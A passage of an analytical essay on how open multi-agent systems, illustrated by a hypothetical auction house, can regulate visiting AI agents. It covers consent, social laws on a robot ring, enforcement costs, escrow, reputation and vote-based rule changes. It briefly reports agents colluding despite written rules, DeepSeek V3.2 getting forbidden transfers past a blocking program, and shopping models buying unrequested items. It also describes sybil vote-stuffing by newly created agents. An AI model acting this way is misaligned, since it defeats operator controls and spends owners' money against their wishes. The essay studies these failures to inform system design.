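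Agents built on language models get their goals from their owners' instructions, and their training influences how much weight they give a norm. They don't usually keep a list of goals with numbers attached. In the experiments described earlier, a detailed written rule protected a confidential file, but written rules did little to prevent collusion, so an agent might accept a norm in one setting and ignore it in another.

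A member must also decide whether to stay in the system. It may stay because the system still serves its goals. López y López and colleagues add that it may also stay because of ties to other members, such as unfinished obligations, a group of agents that help one another, and gratitude. In their model, an agent owes gratitude only for help given under a norm with no reward or punishment attached. If that is right, an auction house that attached a fine to every norm would remove gratitude as a reason for its members to stay.

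The remaining tie is coercion. The norms obstruct the agent more than they help it, but if it leaves, another member can block a goal that matters even more to it. For example, A might want to leave an auction house but stay because the house threatens to withhold €200 from an earlier sale.

### Whether voluntary entry answers the complaint

The easiest reply to a complaint about lost autonomy is that the agent knew the rules and entered anyway. Derakhshan and colleagues rely on a similar assumption when they treat entrants as accepting a system's norms voluntarily.

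The reply works well when there are other places to go. Let $v$ be what A would gain from the auction house if its rules cost nothing, $c$ the cost of the rules to A, and $w$ what A could gain elsewhere. A enters when

$$v - c \ge w, \quad \text{or} \quad c \le v - w.$$

Suppose the old table would sell for €150 at this auction house and €140 at a rival. If A enters, the rules cost it at most €10, so they can't be very burdensome. But if the only alternative is a card in a shop window, which would bring in €40, A would accept rules that cost it up to €110. A consents in both cases, but in the second its consent is very weak evidence that the rules are reasonable.

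López y López and colleagues' condition for joining does not include $w$. An agent that cannot realistically avoid a market may easily satisfy the condition, since even a harsh market helps its goals more than it hinders them. Their definition of coercion does not apply either, because nobody has threatened the agent. Under their model, A would therefore be a willing member of a monopoly. That is correct only in the narrow sense that A chose to enter, since A had no say over any individual rule and no realistic way to refuse them all.

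Their example of the business owner depends on the same point. Employees who can find other jobs have some protection against rules that serve only the owner. If they can't, Conte and Castelfranchi's question about whose interest a norm serves becomes more important. An auction house with no rivals could justify a payment deadline to A by pointing out that sellers need their money. It would struggle to justify a rule that agents must load ten advertisements before each bid.

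An agent that enters voluntarily also consents only to the rules in force at the time. López y López and colleagues give the example of an agent that joins a credit bureau to borrow money and can't leave until it has repaid the loan. If the bureau then adds new charges, the borrower's original consent doesn't cover them. An auction house could avoid this problem by applying to each sale the rules in force when bidding opened.

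So the reply answers the complaint if entrants know the rules, have somewhere else to go and can leave before the rules change. If A cannot avoid the market, the market's owner has to justify the rules by how they benefit the members.

### Why the owner should want agents that can choose

Even a system owner with complete control over visiting agents would have reasons to leave them some choice. Haynes, Luck and colleagues argue in *Engineering the emergence of norms* that rigid control can make a system less useful even where it is possible. Agents may have to solve problems the designer did not foresee, perhaps with capabilities the designer did not foresee either.

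Suppose the auction house's software prevents sellers from withdrawing an item once bidding has started, because withdrawals waste bidders' time. A seller then discovers that its table has a cracked leg. Withdrawing the table would cost the bidders €15 in wasted effort, but selling it would cost the seller €60 in transport and a refund. The software forces the sale, which leaves the parties €45 worse off in total than a withdrawal would. If the house allowed withdrawals for a €15 charge, paid to the bidders, the seller would withdraw the table and the bidders would lose nothing.

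More generally, let breaking a rule save the agent $b$ and cost others $h$. If the charge equals $h$, the agent breaks the rule only when

$$b > h,$$

which is when breaking it does more good than harm. The house does not need to know $b$, which depends on facts that only the agent may have. However, it does have to know $h$ and notice every violation. This makes the method suitable for withdrawals, which everyone can see, but not for fake bids, which the house often misses and never wants.

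A designer can write exceptions into a norm, and López y López and colleagues allow for them in their definition. For example, the house could permit the withdrawal of unsafe items. But this only helps with exceptions somebody thought of beforehand.

Norms can also conflict, especially when an agent belongs to several systems. The auction house might require a seller to publish the name of an item's previous owner, while the seller's own company forbids publishing customers' names. An agent unable to break either norm would be stuck, but one that could choose might withhold the name, accept a small penalty and carry on with the sale.

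Open systems especially need agents that can adopt new norms by themselves. López y López and colleagues point out that such an agent can move between societies without changes to its internal design. A could then visit one auction house that requires payment within an hour and another that allows a day. If A's programmer had fixed the deadline in its code, they would have to write a new version for each market with a different deadline.

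Finally, strict terms keep participants away, and probably not the ones the house most wants to exclude. Agents with good alternatives leave first. An honest agent considers the full burden of every rule because it intends to follow them all, but a cheat considers only the expected penalty for a rule it plans to ignore. An additional rule can therefore discourage honest agents more than dishonest ones, unless the house enforces it well.

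An owner should not necessarily want as much autonomy as possible. Haynes and colleagues also note that unplanned behaviour among agents can harm the system. The same ability that lets an agent solve a payment fault in an unforeseen way can also help it find a way to avoid paying.

### The agent's choices and the user's

A's owner, not A, decided to replace the table and sent A to the auction house. Noriega and colleagues hold that agents in a market act autonomously towards one another but derive that autonomy from the people they represent. If so, a rule that stops A from bidding also stops A's owner from bidding through A.

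The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity depended partly on this relationship. According to Ballard Spahr (2026), the Ninth Circuit said in its August ruling that the anti-hacking law concerns access by a person, and it called the agent "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes". Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the ruling as the first by a federal appeals court to apply that law to AI agents of this kind.

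The Ninth Circuit's ruling in Amazon's suit against Perplexity concerns who accesses a computer, and it doesn't give customers a general right to use whatever agent they like. The judges noted the limits of their decision and sent the case back to the lower court, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity* (2026). The Next Web's *Court lets Perplexity's AI agent shop on Amazon, overturning a ban* therefore goes too far in taking the ruling to mean that an agent can shop on Amazon even if Amazon objects.

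Some customers lose more than others when a shop excludes their agent. Someone who wants one kettle can buy it themselves, but a customer who can't easily use the website, or who needs to compare 400 spare parts, may lose the only practical way to buy. Other people's interests also count. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reports Amazon's argument that traffic from AI agents forces it to filter out fraudulent advertising views before it charges advertisers.

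A restriction on an agent can also give its user more control. Walmart lets shoppers set a spending limit for their agents or approve each purchase. Both measures limit how the agent can carry out its task, but they let the shopper decide how the money is spent. Many users would probably welcome such limits, since the models in Visa's shopping tests often bought something the customer had not asked for. By contrast, a rule that agents must choose from a shop's sponsored products would reduce both the agent's and the user's choices.

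A user who claims the agent's freedom as their own must also accept responsibility for what it does. Noriega and colleagues allow an exception for professional rules, since an accountant who breaks the rules of accountancy is personally responsible. Similarly, an auction house might bill A's owner for an unpaid table, but hold A's developer responsible if the developer designed A to hide that it was an agent.

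### Agents trained to obey

If A's developer trained it to do as it is told, a restriction may not take anything from A itself. On one view, A has no autonomy of its own to lose, because it gets its goals from its owner and its freedom to act from its owner's authority. In López y López and colleagues' terms, it would have goals but no motivations, which would make it an agent but not an autonomous one. The Ninth Circuit's description of Perplexity's assistant as a tool fits this view but adds little support, because the court was interpreting a statute.

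The other answer is based on how such agents behave. López y López and colleagues define motivations as desires or preferences that affect the outcome of an agent's reasoning, and the definition does not require the agent to have chosen them. Training can produce such preferences. A model that refuses to place fake bids for its owner is acting on a preference that its owner does not share. People also get many of their values from their upbringing, and few would say that being raised to be honest leaves someone without autonomy.

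Training an agent to obey doesn't settle whom it should obey, either. If the auction house tells A to pay and A's owner tells it not to, A will in effect accept one instruction and reject the other, whatever it does. Its developer may have decided in advance which should take priority, but is unlikely to have foreseen every conflict.

The auction house should plan for the behaviour that the second answer describes, because an operator has to deal with an agent that behaves this way whether or not its preferences are truly its own. In Abdullah X's experiment, for instance, DeepSeek V3.2 got forbidden transfers past a blocking program. Even if A is autonomous in this sense, restricting A wrongs it only if it has interests of its own that the restriction could harm, and its choices alone do not show that it has any.

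Noriega and colleagues imagine a virtual world in which each agent acts on its own behalf and the rules apply to the agent itself. A, by contrast, has an owner who pays its debts and wants the table. If the auction house treats A unfairly, A's owner has the clearest complaint.

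## How strict to be: guarantees against autonomy

An operator usually restricts agents so that it can promise something, for example that every seller gets paid. According to the developers of OperA, the framework whose gatekeeper admits agents to roles, the fewer demands a system makes on agents that take up its roles, the more autonomy those agents have, but the less anyone can guarantee about how the whole system will behave. The designer chooses how much to demand based on the application.

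The full deposit that would keep agent A out of the auction fits this description, because without it A could bid but sellers would risk not being paid. But this doesn't mean that every extra rule adds a guarantee, or that dropping a rule always removes one. Research on robots that share a space is useful for testing this because it specifies exactly what each rule forbids and guarantees.

### Social laws

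*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) studies rules that a designer fixes before a system starts running. One example is a plan to put about 100 mobile robots into a building at Stanford, each programmed by a different member of the department. No single person could program them all, and if the robots had to negotiate whenever their paths crossed, they might be negotiating at every step. A rule such as "keep to the right" would prevent head-on collisions without a central programmer or negotiation.

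A social law is a set of pairs $(a, \varphi)$, each of which forbids the action $a$ in every state where the condition $\varphi$ is true. Forbidding all movement would prevent collisions, but the robots could not reach their destinations. Shoham and Tennenholtz therefore call a law useful only if it also lets agents reach their goals.

Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, state this condition in a general form. For two agents, let $L_1$ and $L_2$ be the sets of strategies that the law leaves them. For every goal $g$ that agent 1 might have, a useful law must satisfy

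$$\exists s_1 \in L_1 \;\; \forall s_2 \in L_2 : (s_1, s_2) \in g.$$

So agent 1 must have a permitted strategy that achieves the goal whatever agent 2 does within the law. The same must hold for agent 2. Every permitted pair of strategies must also meet the safety goals, such as avoiding collisions.

### Robots on a ring

Fitoussi and Tennenholtz apply this to robots on a circular track. The track might have six cells, numbered 1 to 6 clockwise. At each step a robot can move one cell in either direction or stay where it is. Any cell may be a robot's destination, and two robots must never occupy the same cell or collide while swapping places.

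One possible law requires every robot to move one cell clockwise at each step. The robots then never collide, and each visits every cell. But a robot in cell 1 has to make five moves to reach cell 6, which is right next to it.

Fitoussi and Tennenholtz also give a looser law:

- A robot may always move clockwise.
- It may stay where it is unless another robot is in the cell directly behind it, on the anticlockwise side.
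- It may move anticlockwise only if the two cells behind it are both empty.

This law prevents collisions too. If robot X is directly behind robot Y, Y has to move clockwise, so X can safely follow. If one empty cell separates them, Y may not reverse into it, so X can safely enter. If two empty cells separate them, X can move forward while Y moves back, and they end up next to each other.

| Law | Are collisions possible? | Can a robot be sure of reaching every cell? | Moves from cell 1 to cell 6 | Permitted actions at each step |
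|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law | Yes | No | One, if nobody gets in the way | Three |
| Nobody moves | No | No | Never arrives | One |
| Everyone moves clockwise | No | Yes | Five | One |
| The looser law | No | Yes | One if cells 5 and 6 are empty, otherwise up to five | One to three |

The table shows that the trade-off does not always hold. "Nobody moves" and "everyone moves clockwise" leave the robots equally little choice, but only the clockwise law lets them reach their destinations. The looser law gives the robots more autonomy than either. It also provides both of the clockwise law's guarantees, one of which "nobody moves" lacks.

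Restrictions can also make an agent more able to get what it wants. With no law, a robot has three actions to choose from but can't be sure of reaching any other cell safely. Even staying still is risky, because another robot may drive into it. Shoham and Tennenholtz build this into their model. If $T(s, a, \ell)$ is the set of states that might follow when an agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ under law $\ell$, then a stricter law can only narrow the possibilities for an action that it still permits:

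$$T(s, a, \ell_{strict}) \subseteq T(s, a, \ell_{loose}).$$

*Norms, institutions, and digital veils of uncertainty* (Alston, 2024) describes something similar in large human groups, where social rules make people less uncertain about their own options partly by limiting what others can do.

### Rules that give nothing in return

Fitoussi and Tennenholtz call a useful law minimal if no other useful law forbids only some of what it forbids. They prove that the looser law on the ring is minimal. If it also let a robot reverse when another robot is two cells behind, the two robots might both enter the cell between them. Preventing this would require a new restriction on moving clockwise.

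The trade-off therefore applies once a law is minimal, because removing any prohibition then loses a guarantee. Before that point, the designer can give agents more freedom without losing any guarantee. Suppose the auction house requires winners to pay by bank transfer within an hour. If the aim is only that sellers receive their money on time, the house can accept any method that delivers it within the hour.

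A system may have several minimal laws. On the ring, the looser law has a mirror image that always permits anticlockwise moves and would work equally well. Neither is stricter than the other, so the designer needs some other reason to choose between them.

Whether a law is minimal also depends on which guarantees the designer wants. Under the clockwise law, anyone who knows where a robot started can work out where it will be 50 steps later. The looser law doesn't allow this prediction. If a technician has to reach into cell 3 at a fixed time, the clockwise law may not be too strict. An operator should write down everything it needs to guarantee before deciding that a rule is unnecessary.

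Roles can be stricter than necessary too. In another of Fitoussi and Tennenholtz's examples, several computers have to agree on 0 or 1 by time $T$, and the result must reflect the initial values of those that spoke first. A simple solution is to appoint one computer as the "general", which announces its value in the first round. The others adopt that value and never change it.

The minimal law still includes a general but requires much less of it. Any computer may speak first if it announces its initial value. The computers may change their values before time $T$, but by then all must adopt the majority of the values announced in the first round in which any computer spoke. The general has to speak only if no other computer has done so by time $T-1$. Similarly, an auction house could let buyers and sellers settle a delivery date themselves and have the auctioneer set one only if they haven't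 agreed by the deadline.

### Simple laws and hard searches

Loosening a law often makes it harder to follow. A robot can obey the clockwise law without any sensors, but under the looser law it has to know whether the two cells behind it are empty. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz therefore treat simplicity as a separate criterion. They group the states in which a law permits the same actions, and a law is simpler if it makes fewer distinctions between states. The clockwise law has one group and the looser law has three, because a robot may have one, two or three permitted actions depending on what is behind it.

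They compare this to overtaking on a country road. A rule that permits overtaking when no car is coming works well by day, but at night, with poor headlights, it may be safer to forbid overtaking. The auction house faces the same problem if its visitors differ in ability. Even a basic agent can follow the rule "never withdraw an item once bidding has started". The rule "withdraw an item only if this does more good than harm" gives sellers more freedom, but requires judgement that some may lack.

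Shoham and Tennenholtz's larger example shows how inefficient a simple law can be. Their robots move on an $n$ by $n$ grid. Robots that cannot sense one another can avoid collisions if they all follow a single winding path through the whole grid, but reaching even a nearby cell may take about $n^2$ steps. If robots can see their immediate neighbours, they can follow a more complicated law with one-way lanes and priority at junctions. On a large grid with relatively few robots, a journey that would take a lone robot $t$ steps then takes about $t + 2n$.

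Finding a good law can be very difficult. Suppose that a law for the ring depends only on which cell a robot is in and must leave the robot at least one of its three actions. Each cell then has seven possible sets of permitted actions, so there are $7^6 = 117{,}649$ possible laws for six cells and about 80 quadrillion for 20 cells.

Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that finding a useful law is NP-complete in general. A computer can check a proposed law quickly, but no known method always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz show that starting with a law that already works doesn't help much, because deciding whether the designer can safely lift even one prohibition is NP-hard, which means at least as difficult as any NP-complete problem.

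Some special cases are easier. Shoham and Tennenholtz give a fast method for agents made up of a few largely independent parts, where only a small, fixed number of laws affects what happens to each part. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz give a fast method for agents that each have a standard plan. Their method works through the plans step by step and forbids only the actions that would disrupt another agent's plan. Agents can still abandon their own plans if their goals change.

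These results concern finding the best law automatically for any system, which designers often don't need to do. Shoham and Tennenholtz point out that anyone can see the benefit of keeping to one side of the road without simulating every driver's route. The designer also has to do the work only once if the system stays the same. But an open system changes as agents come and go, so the auction house may have to reconsider its rules repeatedly. It will probably have to settle for removing obviously unnecessary rules, without knowing whether the remaining set is minimal.

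### If some agents disobey

All these guarantees assume that every agent obeys the law. Shoham and Tennenholtz acknowledge this and ask how vulnerable such a society would be to rogue agents. In an open system, each agent normally has a different designer, and Tennenholtz (1998) notes that it may then be irrational for some agents to follow certain laws.

A stricter law can be less safe than a looser one when an agent fails. Suppose robot Y breaks down in cell 2 and robot X arrives behind it in cell 1. The clockwise law requires X to drive into Y. The looser law lets X wait in cell 1 if cell 6 is empty, but it also forces X to move forward if a third robot is in cell 6. An agent with some choice can sometimes limit the damage another agent causes, but a law designed for obedient agents won't always allow the action needed.

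The auction house can restore some of the lost guarantees by blocking violations or deterring them with penalties. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz suggest that a less restrictive law may be easier to enforce, especially where agents obey only out of self-interest. This seems plausible, since agents that lose little by following a rule have little reason to break it. But the house still has to pay for enforcement, and the expense may determine how strict it should be.

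### Comparing the costs

A hypothetical auction house with 1,000 trades a year forbids sellers to change an item's description once bidding has started. The house can block all such changes, or it can leave them possible and check a sample of trades afterwards.

Blocking costs €1 per trade, or €1,000 in total. It also loses €600 by stopping 20 useful corrections worth €30 each, such as a seller's admission that a table has a cracked leg. Checking a sample costs €250 and lets through ten dishonest changes, each of which does €40 of harm.

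| | Blocking | Sampling, €40 of harm per violation | Sampling, €400 of harm per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost | €1,000 | €250 | €250 |
| Useful exceptions lost | €600 | €0 | €0 |
| Harm from violations | €0 | €400 | €4,000 |
| Total | €1,600 | €650 | €4,250 |

Sampling is much cheaper when a violation does €40 of harm, and blocking is much cheaper when it does €400. If $h$ is the harm per violation, blocking is better when

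$$250 + 10h > 1{,}600, \quad \text{that is, when } h > 135.$$

At €40 per violation, sampling remains cheaper for up to 33 violations. The number of violations is unlikely to stay fixed, because it depends on whether the penalty deters sellers and on how many of them learn that the house checks only a sample.

Rare disasters can also account for most of the average harm. Suppose nine violations in ten do €40 of harm and the tenth does €1,000. The average harm is then €136, just enough to make blocking the better choice, even though a typical violation does less than a third of the harm that would justify blocking.

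The operator may choose badly because other people bear some of the costs. If it counts only its own spending, it compares €1,000 for blocking with €250 for sampling, and chooses sampling however much harm the violations do. Making the operator compensate the victims would correct this, but could make the operator too strict. If each violation does €100 of harm, sampling costs €1,250 in total and blocking costs €1,600. But the operator doesn't pay for the lost corrections, so blocking costs it only €1,000, and it will block even though sampling costs less overall.

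The house doesn't have to treat every trade alike. Suppose that 100 of the trades involve antiques, where a violation does €400 of harm, and that violations and useful corrections are spread evenly over all trades. Sampling everything would cost €1,010. Blocking changes only for antiques and sampling the rest would cost €745:

$$\underbrace{100 + 60}_{\text{antiques}} + \underbrace{225 + 360}_{\text{other trades}} = 745.$$

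So it can make sense to be strict in one part of a system and relaxed in another. But the house has to identify the antiques reliably, or sellers will describe them as ordinary furniture to avoid the stricter rule.

### Contracts with individual agents

A system can also set different requirements for different agents, as OperA's negotiated contracts allow. The auction house could require most buyers to deposit the full price, while under agent A's contract, A's bids count only once A has the money.

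Both contracts protect sellers equally, because a bid counts only if there is money to back it. The auction house makes the trade-off between guarantees and autonomy easier by keeping the guarantee fixed and negotiating only how each agent will meet it.

Offering different contracts becomes less attractive as their number grows. Other members can't predict what a buyer will do if they don't know its terms, and the house has to check each agent against different duties. Large customers may also negotiate exceptions that small ones can't get. A short public list of contracts would avoid most of these problems but suit fewer agents.

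### Norms instead of fixed procedures

A protocol specifies which steps agents must take, while a norm may specify only what they must achieve or avoid. In his doctoral thesis, *Autonomy vs. Conformity* (2009), Aldewereld examined the choice between them for agents that help the police share information. Such agents can share too little, so that investigators miss relevant facts, or too much, which violates people's privacy.

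Programmers often build the law directly into the software. If the law changes, somebody has to search the design and code for every part that depended on the old version. Aldewereld proposes stating the norms explicitly instead. The institution can then confine agents to procedures known to comply, or it can watch what they do and punish violations. He prefers monitoring and punishment, because fixed procedures severely reduce the agents' autonomy. He still uses the law to derive protocols that agents can use for common tasks.

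Explicit norms also let designers specify what should happen after a violation. In a passage quoted in the AISB proceedings, Meyer and Wieringa complained that specifications often simply ruled out illegal behaviour, although it is very important to say what should happen if it occurs. For example, auction software that assumes every winner pays may have no procedure for dealing with a winner who doesn't.

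An auction house could combine norms and protocols in this way. It could publish a standard payment procedure and treat any agent that follows it as compliant. Agent A could use another method if the seller received €300 within the hour, but A would be responsible if the money arrived late. This would give cautious agents a safe option while letting capable ones look for a better method.

*Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) describes agents that help to arrange vaccinations during a pandemic, when it is very important to be able to change rules quickly. A new variant of the virus may change who is eligible, and new safety data may change which vaccine a patient should receive. Patients may also live in one country and be registered at a clinic in another. If the eligibility rules are explicit, the authorities can replace them without rewriting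 the booking software.

An agent that can break a norm could also help here. Thawed vaccine soon spoils, so if a patient doesn't turn up, the agent could give the dose to someone who isn't yet eligible and report the exception.

Aldewereld's preference for punishment is less convincing when the harm cannot be undone. If an agent reveals the name of a police informant, no later penalty can make the name secret again. In such cases, blocking the disclosure would be better, even though this will sometimes delay a legitimate request.

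### Letting agents choose how to be regulated

Agents could decide for themselves how much regulation they need. In *Self-regulation through social institutions*, Hahn, Fley and Florian (2006) propose electronic markets in which agents activate institutions while the market is running. The three types of institution differ in who or what creates, changes and protects the rules. Agents choose a suitable type and also decide whether to comply. The researchers suggest that this helps to balance autonomy and order, and that an open market could become almost as reliable as a closed one.

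For a simple illustration, suppose that A is about to buy a table for €300 and can pay €6 for a third party to hold the money in escrow. If the seller fails to deliver with probability $p$ and escrow always refunds the buyer, it is worth the fee when

$$300p > 6, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 0.02.$$

With a well-known seller that fails 1% of the time, A's expected loss without escrow is €3, so compulsory escrow would leave A €3 worse off. With a stranger that fails 5% of the time, the expected loss is €15, and escrow saves A €9. A can often judge better than the auction house which kind of seller it is dealing with.

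Hahn, Fley and colleagues (2007), in *Social Reputation*, tested reputation as a form of self-regulation in a simulated market with 90 providers and 30 customers. They compared two kinds of reputation, "image" and "prestige", with a market that had neither. When 10% of providers were cheats and agents could send very few messages, fraud fell about as much with image as with no reputation system. Prestige spread information much more widely. After 100 rounds with prestige, 74 of the 90 providers knew more than three quarters of the cheats, while 61 providers in the market without a reputation system still knew fewer than a quarter.

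With more messages allowed, both kinds of reputation, image and prestige, eventually eliminated fraud, even when 30% of providers began as cheats. When some agents lied about others, though, only prestige stopped the lies. So the choice of regulation matters, and agents could choose badly. These results come from simple simulated agents, and reputation is harder to maintain where fake reviews are as cheap as they are on ERC-8004's registries.

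This kind of choice works best when it affects only the agents that make it and their owners. If A skips escrow and the table never arrives, A's owner loses the money. But a seller and a friend might choose a market with no rule against fake bids, and the other buyers would then pay higher prices. The auction house can let its members choose how to protect themselves, but it has to set the rules that protect other people.

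### Rules that members can change

Members could also change the rules for everyone. Artikis (2010), in *A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems*, describes a system in which they can do this while it is running. In his example, agents share a resource that only one of them may use at a time, and a chair decides whose turn it is. Some core rules are permanent, but members can change three others:

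- How the chair chooses the next user (four options, such as first come, first served).
- How many times in a row one agent may have the resource (three, six or nine).
- Whether a user may do anything with the resource or only what it requested (two options).

This gives $4 \times 3 \times 2 = 24$ possible rulebooks. To switch to a different one, a member has to propose it and another member has to second it. If nobody objects, the switch takes effect immediately. Otherwise, the members debate it and vote.

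The designer can check all 24 rulebooks in advance and exclude the bad ones. For instance, Artikis excludes any rulebook that gives priority to agents requesting a particular use but lets them use the resource for something else. An auction house could do the same. With two payment deadlines, three sizes of deposit and a choice of whether to allow withdrawals, it would have 12 rulebooks to check. If it excluded every combination that left sellers without adequate protection, it could let members change the rules and still guarantee that protection.

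Members may have good reasons to change the rules, such as reducing how often one agent can use the resource when the system becomes crowded. In P2P Foundation's *Engineering Self-Organising Electronic Institutions*, Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis argue that when agents compete for limited resources and errors are likely, a lasting and fair method of distribution is more important than an optimal distribution. They base such methods on collective decisions.

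But members may also propose changes for their own benefit, as Artikis acknowledges, and in an open system a group can bring in new agents to vote. Suppose an auction house has 1,000 members and only 120 vote, about the same proportion as were active on Moltbook. If all 120 oppose a proposal, an attacker needs 121 new agents to win a simple majority. Requiring a two-thirds majority raises that number to 240, which still gives little protection where new identities are almost free.

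Artikis describes several safeguards. The system can keep recent arrivals from voting, exclude agents that have broken the rules, or limit how often the rules change. It can also measure how far a proposed rulebook is from the current one, estimate its effect on the whole system, and restrict changes that do badly on these tests. Making recent arrivals wait to vote has the same weakness as the waiting period at ClawHub, so giving each owner one vote would be better if the house can identify the owners.

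The voting rules also need protection. In Artikis's system, members can hold a higher-level vote to change the majority required for ordinary votes. He mentions that the higher level might need only a simple majority while ordinary changes need two thirds. Then 51% of the voters could lower the ordinary requirement to a simple majority and pass whatever they liked. The top level's rules are fixed, so the designer should make them at least as strict as those below.

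Existing members can also change the rules to favour themselves. If newcomers can't vote, established sellers might vote for a deposit large enough to keep out new competitors. If agents lose their vote when they break a rule, a majority could forbid something that its opponents often do and then exclude them from later votes. Sellers who outnumber buyers might vote to make buyers pay for every failed delivery. The auction house could require separate majorities of buyers and sellers for such changes. It could also put the most important protections, such as the duty to deliver what a buyer has paid for, among the core rules that no vote can alter.
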